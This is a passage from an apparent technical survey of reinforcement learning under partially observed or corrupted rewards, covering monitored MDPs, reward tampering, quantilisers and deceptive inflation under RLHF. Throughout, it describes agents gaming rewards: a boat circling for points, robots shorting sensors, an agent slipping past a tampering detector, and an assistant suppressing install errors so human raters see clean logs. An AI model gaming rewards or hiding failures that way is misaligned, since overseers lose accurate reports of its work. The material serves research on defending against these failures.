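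In an "observe" episode, the agent plans for an artificial reward that directs it towards environment rewards it has never seen. After n tries without seeing a given reward, the main part of this artificial reward is 1 − e^(−c/n), where c sets the level of confidence. This is the highest plausible chance of seeing the reward on each try, given n failed tries. With c = 3, it is 95% after one failed try, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred, so the agent gradually stops looking for the reward. In practice, the number of observe episodes grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

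The paper proves that, with suitable settings and probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the minimax optimum at all but a limited number of steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, that number is at most of the order of

|S| · |A| · H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

where |S| and |A| count joint states and actions, H is the maximum episode length and ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. At γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ alone is ten billion, so the formula is useful for showing how the difficulty scales, not for setting a training budget. The dependence on ρ is hard to avoid. If monitoring reveals a reward 5% of the time, the agent has a 36% chance of seeing nothing in 20 tries and needs about 90 tries to bring that down to 1%. A matching lower bound for a simpler bandit problem shows that no algorithm can do essentially better in this respect.

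The main test was a grid with gold, treasure, a snake and several cells that give a reward of −10 the agent never sees. The new algorithm learned to reach the treasure while avoiding those cells, both when the monitor always worked and when it revealed rewards only 5% of the time. The earlier exploration method kept crossing the cells because nothing corrected its random initial guesses about their rewards. Kazemipour and colleagues note that pessimistic initial guesses would fix this in the long run. When the agent knew in advance how the 5% monitor worked, it needed 30% fewer steps on average. Across the 48 combinations of environment and monitor from the earlier study, the new algorithm did significantly better than the earlier method in 43 and about equally well in five.

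The hidden cells in the main test really were as bad as the algorithm assumed, so its pessimism cost it nothing there.

### Guessing from similar situations

Both algorithms treat each cell as unrelated to the others. But a person who had learned not to spill water in the kitchen wouldn't need separate feedback for the hall. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026; first circulated in 2025) replaces the table of average rewards with a neural network that can extend what it learns to unmonitored places.

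A simulated robot looks after eight plants in a 10 × 10 room. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for watering the floor. In one experiment it saw rewards only in the left half of the room, yet it watered plants about equally well in both halves. The problem is formally unsolvable, because nothing the robot can observe rules out that watering on the right is harmful. A strict minimax agent would treat every action on the right as a possible loss of 1, so it would stay on the left and let half the plants dry out.

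The researchers then added four cacti to the unmonitored half, where watering one gives a reward of −1. The network received a different code for cacti than for plants, but the robot watered them about as often anyway. To measure such failures, Mohammedalamen and Bowling divide the network's squared error on unobservable rewards by its squared error on observable ones. The ratio was 1.004 without cacti and over two billion with them. If the network predicts +1 for watering a cactus and the truth is −1, the squared error is only 4, so the error in the monitored half must have been almost zero to produce such a large ratio. Checking the network's predictions against every reward the robot could observe would not have revealed the failure.

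Their remedy trains 500 networks on the same monitored data, starting each from different random values. Where the data provide little information, the networks tend to disagree. The planning method repeatedly samples ten networks and improves the policy against the one that predicts the worst result. In the test, the monitored half contained both plants and cacti, and the unmonitored half also contained unfamiliar plants. Without the cautious policy, the robot watered one unfamiliar type 4.0 times per episode, compared with 3.3 times for all the ordinary plants in the monitored half. The cautious policy reduced watering of the unfamiliar type by about 80% and watered ordinary plants somewhat more.

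This is milder than minimax because it guards only against worlds that at least one network predicts. Unlike minimax, it gives the policy no reason for caution if all 500 networks make the same wrong prediction. The robot in this test had at least seen cacti, which gave its networks evidence that watering something plant-like can be a mistake.

### Harm during the search for evidence

Caution means giving up some good outcomes, such as the treasure or the plants on the right. An agent that gathers evidence instead has to step on a cell to learn that its reward is −10, and it loses the 10 even when the monitor shows nothing. With a monitor that works 5% of the time, the agent needs an average of 20 monitored visits to see the first −10, and loses 200 in the process. If the reward never appears, the agent loses 900 over the 90 visits needed to rule out a 5% chance of seeing it. Both exploration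 studies omit these losses from their learning curves, which come from test episodes in which the agent follows its current best policy without exploring.

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the robot try unfamiliar actions when its owner is at home and act cautiously when it is alone. The robot then avoids causing harm it can't learn from, but it still wets the floor when it learns from a spill. A separate limit on safety cost, as in a constrained Markov decision process, doesn't help if the monitor hides that cost too, because the algorithm then can't measure how much of the limit it has used.

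The designer can reduce both drawbacks by supplying better values for r_min. If an engineer can rule out the snake and guarantee that going left earns at least 0.2, the minimax rule picks left over the gold without any trials. But the guarantee has to be correct. If the designer enters 0 for a hidden cell whose true reward is −10, the agent will walk across it just as it did when it counted missing rewards as zero.

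## A reward sensor that overpays in some states

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats and score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained on this score, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and lost every race, but scored 20% higher on average than human players.

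DeepMind (2020) describes the target points as a shaping reward, meaning extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. A shaping reward can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based, meaning the agent gains reward when some measure of progress rises and loses the same amount when it falls. With potential-based points and no discounting, the boat would have earned a net total of zero for a full circle.

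When the household robot with the absent owner observed a reward, that reward was correct. The boat observes a reward at every step, but in the lagoon the reward is wrong in the same way each time. Because the error is consistent, a solver finds no conflicting rewards, and more trials only confirm the high score. The observed reward is Markov, so the usual algorithms work as intended, but the policy they find is optimal for this incorrect reward.

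### True reward, observed reward and regret

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats the boat race as one case of a wider problem. In another example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. The paper also includes agents that hijack their own reward channel and agents that misread the human behaviour they are supposed to learn from.

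Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, has a finite set of states and a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1 for each state s. It adds a corruption function C for each state, which turns the true reward into the observed reward:

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

The agent sees only R̂, the output of Cₛ. In states where the sensor works, Cₛ returns the true reward unchanged, but in the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is.

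Everitt and colleagues define regret as how much less total true reward the agent is expected to get than someone who knows which world the agent is in. Dividing regret by the number of steps gives the average regret. An average of 0 means the agent eventually does as well as someone with that knowledge, and 1 is the worst possible result.

### Mirror worlds

If any true reward and any corruption are possible, no agent can do well in every world. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing each world with a mirror world.

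1. Take any world with true reward Ṙ and corruption C. In its mirror, the true reward of each state is 1 − Ṙ(s), and the corruption function first flips the reward back and then applies C. The observed rewards are therefore identical in both worlds.
2. An agent that sees the same things behaves in the same way. If it earns a total true reward of G over t steps in the original, it earns t − G in the mirror.
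3. Let M be the highest total any policy can earn in the original and m the lowest. The agent's regret there is M − G. In the mirror, the highest possible total is t − m, so the agent's regret is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.
4. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.

The last step holds for every pair, including the one with the largest M − m, so every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

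Suppose the house robot has 100 steps to divide between baking, with an observed reward of 0.8 per step, and standing in the shower, with an observed reward of 1. In one world, the observed reward for baking is correct and the true reward for showering is 0. In the mirror world, the true rewards are 0.2 for baking and 1 for showering. Always baking gives a regret of 0 in the first world and 80 in the mirror world, and always showering gives the reverse. Splitting the time equally gives a regret of 40 in both worlds, and no policy can make the larger of the two regrets less than 40.

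The minimax rule that kept an agent away from unobservable rewards does not help here. It worked because the agent could trust the reward for the gold, but this robot has as much reason to doubt the reward for the cakes as the reward for the shower.

The theorem is unsurprising, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. It is still useful because it shows that a designer must assume something about the errors.

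### Knowing about corruption is not enough

An obvious assumption is that the sensor is correct in most states. Everitt and colleagues allow for some safe states where the reward is certain to be correct, such as the laboratory where engineers built the robot. At most q of the remaining states, which they call risky, are corrupt. They also make the environment easy by assuming that the agent can travel between any two states and stay in any of them, and that good states are common. For any δ, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of at least 0.5.

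They then consider an ideal Bayesian agent that knows all this, treats observed rewards only as evidence, and maximises the true reward it expects given that evidence. Even this agent can have an average regret of 1 − 1/n when only two of the n risky states are corrupt.

An example with six rooms shows why. Their observed rewards are 1/6, 2/6, and so on up to 1. The agent visits every room and settles in the one it thinks best, say room 6. In another possible world, room 6 is truly worth 1/6, room 1 is truly worth 1, and the other four observed rewards are correct. Only two rooms are corrupt, and good rooms are as common as before. The agent observes the same six rewards, so it settles in room 6 again and gets 1/6 per step when it could have had 1. Its average regret is 5/6, and with a hundred rooms it would be 0.99. A different prior might lead the agent to prefer another room, but we can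 then construct a world in the same way where that room has the lowest true reward. Rechecking room 6 doesn't help, because the agent observes a reward of 1 there on every visit.

When corruption occurs at random, a Bayesian could fairly object that this worst case is unlikely. An agent that gives the second world a probability of 1% expects to lose only about 0.008 per step by choosing room 6. But an agent that searches for high rewards also tends to find states where the sensor reads too high. Suppose one state in 1,000 is corrupt and shows a reward of 1, while the others show at most 0.9. A state picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being corrupt, but the state with the highest observed reward is always corrupt. To allow for this, the agent's prior must describe how false rewards differ from true ones.

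*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) shows that if the reward corruption is "spiky" enough, an algorithm can detect the corrupt states, and any common learning algorithm can then find the best policy. The method did both in two simple gridworlds.

### Checking a reward from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the shower breaks the sensor, every measurement of the shower's reward comes from a broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues therefore study decoupled feedback, where an agent in one state can observe another state's reward. A corrupt state may give false information about any state, while an uncorrupted state gives only correct information.

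They illustrate this with two states whose true rewards are each 0 or 1. At most one of the states is corrupt. In the table, each pair gives the reward of state 1 and then of state 2, and a question mark means the agent can't observe that reward from its current state.

| Feedback | Observed from state 1 | Observed from state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
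| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), because it would require both states to be corrupt. With decoupled feedback, every answer except (0, 1) would require both to be corrupt, so the agent knows that (0, 1) is correct.

The example works because the two observations agree. If the agent had observed (0, 1) from state 1 and (0, 0) from state 2, it would have known that one state was corrupt but not which. An observation from a third state would have settled it. In general, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state either from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states. With more than 2q states, at most q observations are wrong and at least q + 1 are right, so a majority vote gives the correct answer. Everitt and colleagues prove that the Bayesian agent's average regret then falls to zero. Their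 proof uses a random walk, and its bound on the learning time for a 5 × 5 grid with five actions is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps, so it does not show that the agent learns quickly.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes each state's reward only from that state, and one observation point exceeds 2q only if q is zero. A robot that receives careful human evaluations when it is back in the laboratory can meet the safe-state condition. A robot that learns values from stories might meet the majority condition, since people can tell a story about the shower almost anywhere. Watching a person act is a borderline case, because what someone does in a state mostly reveals how they value the states they can easily reach from it.

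All this assumes that errors depend on the state the agent is in, not on the state whose reward it is checking. That fits a short-circuited sensor but not the boat race, where the game would give the lagoon the same high score from anywhere on the course and a majority vote would confirm it. Detecting the error takes a different kind of evidence, such as a person watching the race. OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of human evaluation might have stopped the circling. However, a majority vote would also confirm any misconception that all the evaluators shared.

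### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) apply decoupling to actions. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks its supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. The rating takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent maximises approval one step at a time.

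Suppose the supervisor rates picking an apple at 1 and pressing a certain button at 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to the next rating that arrives. An ordinary agent receives 10 for pressing and 1 for picking. Under decoupled approval, an agent that presses half the time adds an average of 5 to every rating, whichever action the rating is about. Pressing then averages 5 and picking averages 6, so the true difference of 1 remains because decoupling has turned an exploitable error into noise that averages out.

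The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D room where the agent collects apples. The room stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. An episode counts as tampering if the observed feedback ever differs from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
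| Ordinary reward with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The approval agents in this table used policy gradients. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

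The tampering detector's results are a reason not to rely on detection alone. It caught every case of tampering by an agent trained without it, but an agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results are averages over only two training runs. The approval came from a network trained on the true reward, whereas a human supervisor would make mistakes. The proof also requires the corruption to shift every rating by the same amount. If pressing the button made the supervisor approve of pressing buttons, the rating for that action would rise more than the others, and decoupling would not remove the incentive to press it.

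Much of the improvement came from using approval, even without decoupling. Agents that maximised approval one step at a time tampered when they came across the blocks, but did not seek them out. *MONA* (2025) develops this idea by training an agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much each step improves later prospects. The agent can still carry out an exploit that takes a single step, but it gains nothing from a step that only sets up a later exploit, unless the overseer approves of that step.

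### Choosing at random among good options

A designer who has no second source of evidence can still make the agent optimise less hard. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantiliser, an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring options rather than always choosing the very best. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates the design with the example of an agent told only to make money on the stock market, which might cause a crash because its instructions don't penalise one.

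In Everitt and colleagues' version, the agent wanders until it has visited every state. It then picks one state at random from all those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. Let N be the number of states in that group. At most q of them are corrupt and might be worth 0, and the rest are worth at least δ, so the expected reward per step is at least

δ(1 − q/N)

Good states are common by assumption, so N is at least (1 − δ) times the total number of states, |S|. Lowering δ enlarges the group and makes a corrupt choice less likely, but it also lowers the reward the agent is willing to accept. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives

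average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

With 10 corrupt states out of 10,000, δ is about 0.97. At least 316 states qualify, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most about 3%. The average regret is at most about 0.06, while under the same assumptions the Bayesian agent's average regret could be close to 1.

Randomising helps because it makes the agent's choice hard to predict. In the boat race and the shower, the corrupt states are the ones a maximiser prefers. If corrupt states were scattered at random instead, picking the state with the highest observed reward would be no riskier than picking any other.

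The bound also assumes that the agent can earn reward by staying in one place, which a racing boat can't do. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies wouldn't solve this, since many of them could circle the same lagoon in slightly different ways. Everitt and colleagues' general version instead requires the candidate policies to draw their reward from separate sets of states, and picks each policy with a probability proportional to the size of its set. The resulting guarantee is often weak. If a robot's route has four states and only two give a reward of 1, its average reward is 0.5, so δ can't exceed 0.5 and the bound allows a regret of 0.5 even with no corruption. The general method also has to evaluate every stationary policy, and Everitt and colleagues call it unsuitable for practical use.

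One speculative estimate is that a quantilising boat would need to give up about 20% of its observed reward before the group of policies it chooses from included winning ones. That seems a small loss, but nobody counted how many winning and non-winning policies would be in the group.

### The gridworld tests

Everitt and colleagues tested the simpler version on a 5 × 5 grid. One tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9, and the other tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Softmax Q-learning chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values.

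| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning had an average observed reward of about 0.92 in every grid, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile.

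The formula gives δ = 0.8 for one corrupt tile in 25, which produced the best result with four goal tiles but the worst of the three quantilisers with one goal tile. The assumption about common good states explains much of the difference. At δ = 0.8 it requires a fifth of the tiles, or five, to be worth 0.8 or more, which is nearly true with four goal tiles but far from true with one. But the agent that scored 0.049 can't have been choosing evenly between the one goal tile and the corrupt tile, because that would have averaged 0.45.

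Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.45 for the quantilisers. A quantiliser picks one place and stays there, and in an unlucky run that place can be the corrupt tile. The agent must also visit every state before it chooses, and the proof assumes that none of those visits does lasting damage.

The poor result for softmax shows that it matters what an agent randomises over. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 actions lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that randomises over actions will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, while a quantiliser that randomises over the two states avoids it half the time.

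### Starting from what people do

A quantiliser can avoid visiting every state if it draws on human demonstrations. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, ranks demonstrations by observed reward and trains an agent to imitate the top fraction f. If the imitation is exact, no behaviour is more than 1/f times as likely as it was among the demonstrators. Suppose one demonstration in 1,000 uses a trick that causes a loss of 10, which the observed reward doesn't include. The average loss is 0.01 per demonstration. An agent that imitates the top 10% uses the trick in at most one episode in 100, for an average loss of at most 0.1. An agent that maximises observed reward would use the trick every time if it scored highest.

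This guarantee applies when the observed reward overstates performance, or understates it by a limited amount. If it can understate performance without limit, quantilising has no guarantee, and plain imitation is the safest choice.

Carey tested the method on three tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and a standard learning agent leaned until it fell over. In another, a car was rewarded for its distance to the right, so it stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilisers earned more true reward than the maximising agent on all three. They did much better than imitation of all the demonstrations only on the hopping task, and only when imitating the top 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two,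 including pinball, the one task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

### The boat race in 2026

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had language models play a simplified boat race on a text grid. The boat earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while a hidden score measures its progress around the track. The instructions described the available moves but not the goal.

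Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto an arrow tile and back off, and its hidden score averaged 12.7. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 48.4, close to the maximum. Another version of the same model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored −9.1. Instructions to complete laps raised its score to 22.0, still less than half of Qwen3-235B-Thinking's.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on the observed reward. Those with 7 and 14 billion parameters both settled into the loop, with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. In the original boat race, OpenAI's agent scored more by circling than by finishing, so a better optimiser would also have circled. In the grid, by contrast, the loop earned no more reward than the intended behaviour, since Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an observed reward of 24 by completing laps. The trained models found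 the loop first and never tried a lap.

Extra randomness did not help the models escape. A small bonus for varied output had no effect, and one ten times larger made the models incoherent. The bonus encouraged variety in individual words, but the boat needed to stick with a different route for a whole lap. Finer credit assignment, which Çağatan and Zhao tried on two other gridworlds, didn't help either.

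Randomising over whole candidates works better, though the gains are modest. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robots that generate N candidate actions and carry out the one that a learned verifier scores highest. As N grows, the chosen action is more likely to be one that the verifier has overrated. The remedy is to choose randomly among the candidates, favouring higher scores, much as a quantiliser would. With 75 candidates, the better settings raised the rate of safe task completion by 8 to 9 percentage points, from 43.8% without a verifier. Making the choice more random lost most of that gain, and no single setting was best for both task success and safety under every type of verifier error.

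## A software assistant rated by people who see only part of its work

An assistant is setting up a computer. It installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on the card. If the CUDA installation fails, the computer prints an error, but the assistant can discard such messages by adding a few characters to its command. A person later rates the work from the log.

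This reverses the warehouse robot's problem. The assistant sees the full state, and the person who supplies the reward has to guess that state, so giving the assistant more memory doesn't help. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, use this example to work out what training on such ratings produces.

### Learning returns from comparisons

A reward function for a good installation is hard to write down. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns one from people's choices. A rater compares two records of the agent's behaviour and picks the one they prefer. A program fits a reward function that predicts these choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the agent on that function. Developers have used versions of this method for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

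The usual model of the rater, called Boltzmann rationality, is a logistic curve. If s and s′ are two state sequences with returns G(s) and G(s′), the rater prefers s with probability

P(s preferred to s′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(s) − G(s′))))

where β measures how consistent the rater is. With β = 1, a sequence that is better by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one that is better by 2 wins 88%.

The program can work backwards from win rates to differences in return. If s wins 88% of the time, its return must be higher by ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. With unlimited comparisons, the program learns the difference between any two returns, which determines every return up to one constant. Adding the same constant to every return doesn't change which policy is best, so the program can find the best policy from the comparisons of a rater who sees everything.

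The rater's mistakes are useful because a rater who never made any would reveal only how the sequences rank, not how much better one is than another. Filan (2024) discussed this with Emmons, one of Lang's co-authors, in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, and Emmons agreed that the model is a generous assumption.

### What a blank log is worth

In the installation example, the drivers are worth 1 and CUDA is worth 10. A failed CUDA installation has a penalty of 5, and hiding the failure adds a further penalty r.

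After the message confirming the drivers, the log can show that CUDA succeeded, show an error, or show nothing. A log that shows nothing has two explanations. Either the assistant stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1, or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the error, for a return of −4 − r. If the rater gives the second explanation a probability h, the blank log looks worth

(1 − h) · 1 + h · (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

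A visible error is worth −4, so hiding a failure improves the rating whenever h is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1 that threshold is 83%, so a rater can think a hidden failure is quite likely and still rate the blank log above a visible error.

The table gives each policy's average return and how good it looks to the rater, with r = 1.

| Policy | True return (CUDA works 50% of the time, h = 50%) | Apparent return | True return (CUDA works 10% of the time, h = 90%) | Apparent return |
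|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, leave errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the CUDA installation succeeds half the time, training selects the policy that hides errors, although leaving them visible is better. When it rarely succeeds, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers, but a suspicious rater gives that policy the lowest rating of the three. Training then selects the policy that attempts CUDA and leaves errors visible, even though the installation will probably fail, because a visible error proves to the rater that the assistant hid nothing.

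A more suspicious rater would solve the first problem, because hiding errors no longer improves the assistant's rating once h exceeds 83%, but no level of suspicion solves the second. If the assistant tries CUDA with errors hidden, a failure leaves the same log as stopping would, and a success leaves a better one, so the hidden attempt always looks better than stopping as long as CUDA has any chance of working. When that chance is below one third, stopping is the best policy, but ordinary RLHF cannot select it.

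### The objective that training maximises

The same reasoning applies to any task of this kind. Let o be what the rater sees of the sequence s, and let B(s′ | o) be the probability the rater then gives to each sequence s′ that might have happened. The apparent return of s is

G_obs(s) = sum over s′ of B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

The rater's choices depend on differences in G_obs. The program treats these choices as if the rater had seen all of s, so when it inverts the logistic curve, it uses G_obs as the true return. Reinforcement learning then maximises J_obs(π), the average of G_obs under the policy π, instead of J(π), the average true return.

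Averaging over many comparisons removes the random part of the rater's choices but not the gap between G_obs and G, which is systematic. The agent can exploit this gap when it can produce observations that make its work look better than it is. The gap comes from a sensible inference by a rater who lacks information, unlike the error in the boat's score in the lagoon.

The gap would disappear if the rater knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly. A rater who knew that the assistant always tried CUDA with errors hidden would read every blank log as a failure. But the policy changes during training, partly because of what the rater believes, so a correct belief has to match the policy it helps to create. Filan points out that a rater who puts the chance of deception at 1% may produce a deceptive assistant, while one who puts it at 80% may produce an assistant that keeps proving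 it isn't deceptive.

A separate safety cost doesn't solve the problem if the same rater estimates it. Suppose each hidden failure has a safety cost of 1, half of all installations fail, and the assistant hides every failure. The true average cost is 0.5 per installation. A rater with h = 20% would record an average of 0.1, so the assistant could appear to meet a safety limit even though its true cost is five times the recorded cost.

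### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues split the rater's error into two parts. The overestimation error of a sequence is E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), and the underestimation error is E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)). Averaging each over the sequences a policy produces gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). They then compare the learned policy with a policy that is truly optimal:

- Deceptive inflation means that the learned policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher J_obs than the optimal policy.
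- Overjustification means that the learned policy has a lower underestimation error and a lower true return than the optimal policy.

Emmons illustrates both with a child who has to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room on every trip, so that the parents see it while trying to watch television, is overjustification. Neither definition requires intent, and trial and error is enough to find behaviour that leaves the rater with a false belief.

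The main theorem covers RLHF with unlimited comparisons, a Boltzmann-rational rater and deterministic observations, so a given state always looks the same. If the learned policy maximises only J_obs and the optimal policy maximises only J, the learned policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any sequence, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, since at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over a policy's sequences gives

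Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

The learned policy has a higher J_obs than the optimal policy and a lower J, so the right-hand side is larger for the learned policy, and the left-hand side must be too. This requires a higher Ē⁺ or a lower Ē⁻. A higher Ē⁺ together with the higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and a lower Ē⁻ together with the lower J is called overjustification.

The overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5 in the table's first setting, and the underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0 in the second. By the same equation, a policy that loses true return must gain at least as much from the rater's errors. The true return falls by 0.5 in the first setting and by 3.5 in the second.

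Very little of this depends on RLHF. Emmons expects the same trade-off in any process that maximises how good people believe the outcome to be, and the paper extends the result to direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The theorem doesn't quantify the loss. An overestimation error also doesn't prove that a policy is bad, since Lang and colleagues give an example in which the best available policy looks better than it is.

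Filan questioned whether overjustification is much of a worry, since it keeps people informed. Emmons described it as a loss that comes with being cautious more than a new danger. That seems right for the child with the broom, but the loss can include harm. In the software example, the suspicious rater's feedback trains the assistant to attempt an installation with a 90% chance of failure, mostly because of what the log will show.

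### What a model of the rater's belief can recover

Part of the problem is that the program is wrongly designed as if the rater saw everything. If it instead had an accurate model of the rater's beliefs, it could treat each rating as the average return over the sequences the rater had in mind, and try to work out the individual returns.

A second example from the paper shows how this can succeed. The assistant installs Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation prints nothing, so a blank log means the assistant either installed NumPy or didn't try. Other logs reveal the value of Python alone. If the rater is 90% sure that a blank log means NumPy was installed, and rates the blank log 4.5 above Python alone, then NumPy must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5.

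The CUDA example is harder because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, the ratings determine only the average of their values, which is 10. Values of 110 with error messages off and −90 with them on would produce the same ratings, and an agent trained on those values would hide errors.

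Lang and colleagues describe exactly what remains unknown. Write the rater's beliefs as a matrix **B** that turns a list of returns into a list of apparent returns, and let **Γ** be the matrix that turns rewards for states into returns for sequences. The feedback leaves a change in the returns undetected, apart from a constant, if **B** turns that change into zero and some set of state rewards could produce it. They call the set of such changes the ambiguity:

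ambiguity = ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**

If this set contains only zero, the comparisons determine the returns as fully as if the rater had seen everything. If it contains anything else, no algorithm can choose correctly among the remaining candidate return functions without further assumptions. Some of those candidates can be dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, a return function that fits the feedback perfectly leads to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF.

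Nobody will know **B** exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in **B** produces an error in the inferred returns that is at most proportional to it, though the constant of proportionality can be large. If the program uses 80% for the rater's confidence when it is really 90%, it values NumPy at 4.5/0.8, or about 5.6, which is about 12% too high. If the true confidence is 10%, the blank log gets only 0.5 more than Python alone. Using 20% is the same ten-point error, but it gives NumPy a value of 2.5, which is 50% too low.

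The researchers tested both tasks with a simulated rater. They fitted a reward function to the rater's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of sequences, then computed the policy that maximized this reward. All ten runs in each setting produced the same policy. The last column shows how much true return ordinary RLHF lost compared with the best policy.

| Setting | Ordinary RLHF | With the rater's belief modelled | Loss under ordinary RLHF |
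|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA works 50% of the time, 50% suspicion | Hides errors | Hides errors | 0.5 |
| CUDA works 10% of the time, 90% suspicion | Tries CUDA with errors visible | Stops after the drivers (optimal) | 3.5 |
| NumPy works 50% of the time, 90% trust in a blank log | Skips NumPy | Installs NumPy quietly (optimal) | 2 |
| NumPy works 50% of the time, 10% trust in a blank log | Installs NumPy with a long log the user dislikes | Installs NumPy quietly (optimal) | 0.5 |

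Modelling the belief led to the best policy in three of the four settings. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those results to luck, because the CUDA task leaves some ambiguity however suspicious the rater is. They also varied the penalties and beliefs under ordinary RLHF. In the CUDA task the policy switched exactly where the formula predicts, and in the NumPy task it matched the formula in all but four of the combinations tested. These results confirm the algebra in tasks with about seven states, but they don't show that anyone could write down **B** for a real rater.

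### Objections to the model of the rater

Lang and colleagues assume that raters' choices follow the logistic curve, though real people's don't. They argue that this assumption is optimistic, so real problems should be at least as bad as the ones they derive. They also construct a case in which training misses the best action whatever rule raters use to choose. Two actions lead to outcomes that look the same, but the better action occasionally leads to a third outcome that looks different. If raters favour the shared appearance, training picks the worse action because it always produces that appearance. If they favour the other appearance, the trained system aims for the third outcome directly.

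This reply is convincing about the failures but not about the proposed fix. Recovering the returns requires inferring exact differences from the rater's choice frequencies, so an unrealistic choice model makes the positive results look better than they should.

The model also has a single rater with fixed values and no memory or mood. Lang and colleagues justify this by pointing to raters who follow a written specification of good behaviour. The specification removes some differences between raters, but a tired rater may still apply it differently from a fresh one.

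The most serious objection is that people don't form probabilities over complete sequences of computer states, let alone report them. Lang and Forré (2025) accept this in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* and describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early RLHF experiment, raters watching a video sometimes thought a simulated hand was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of it. If the program's model of the rater included this mistaken belief, the program could assign the praise to grasping and not to hovering.

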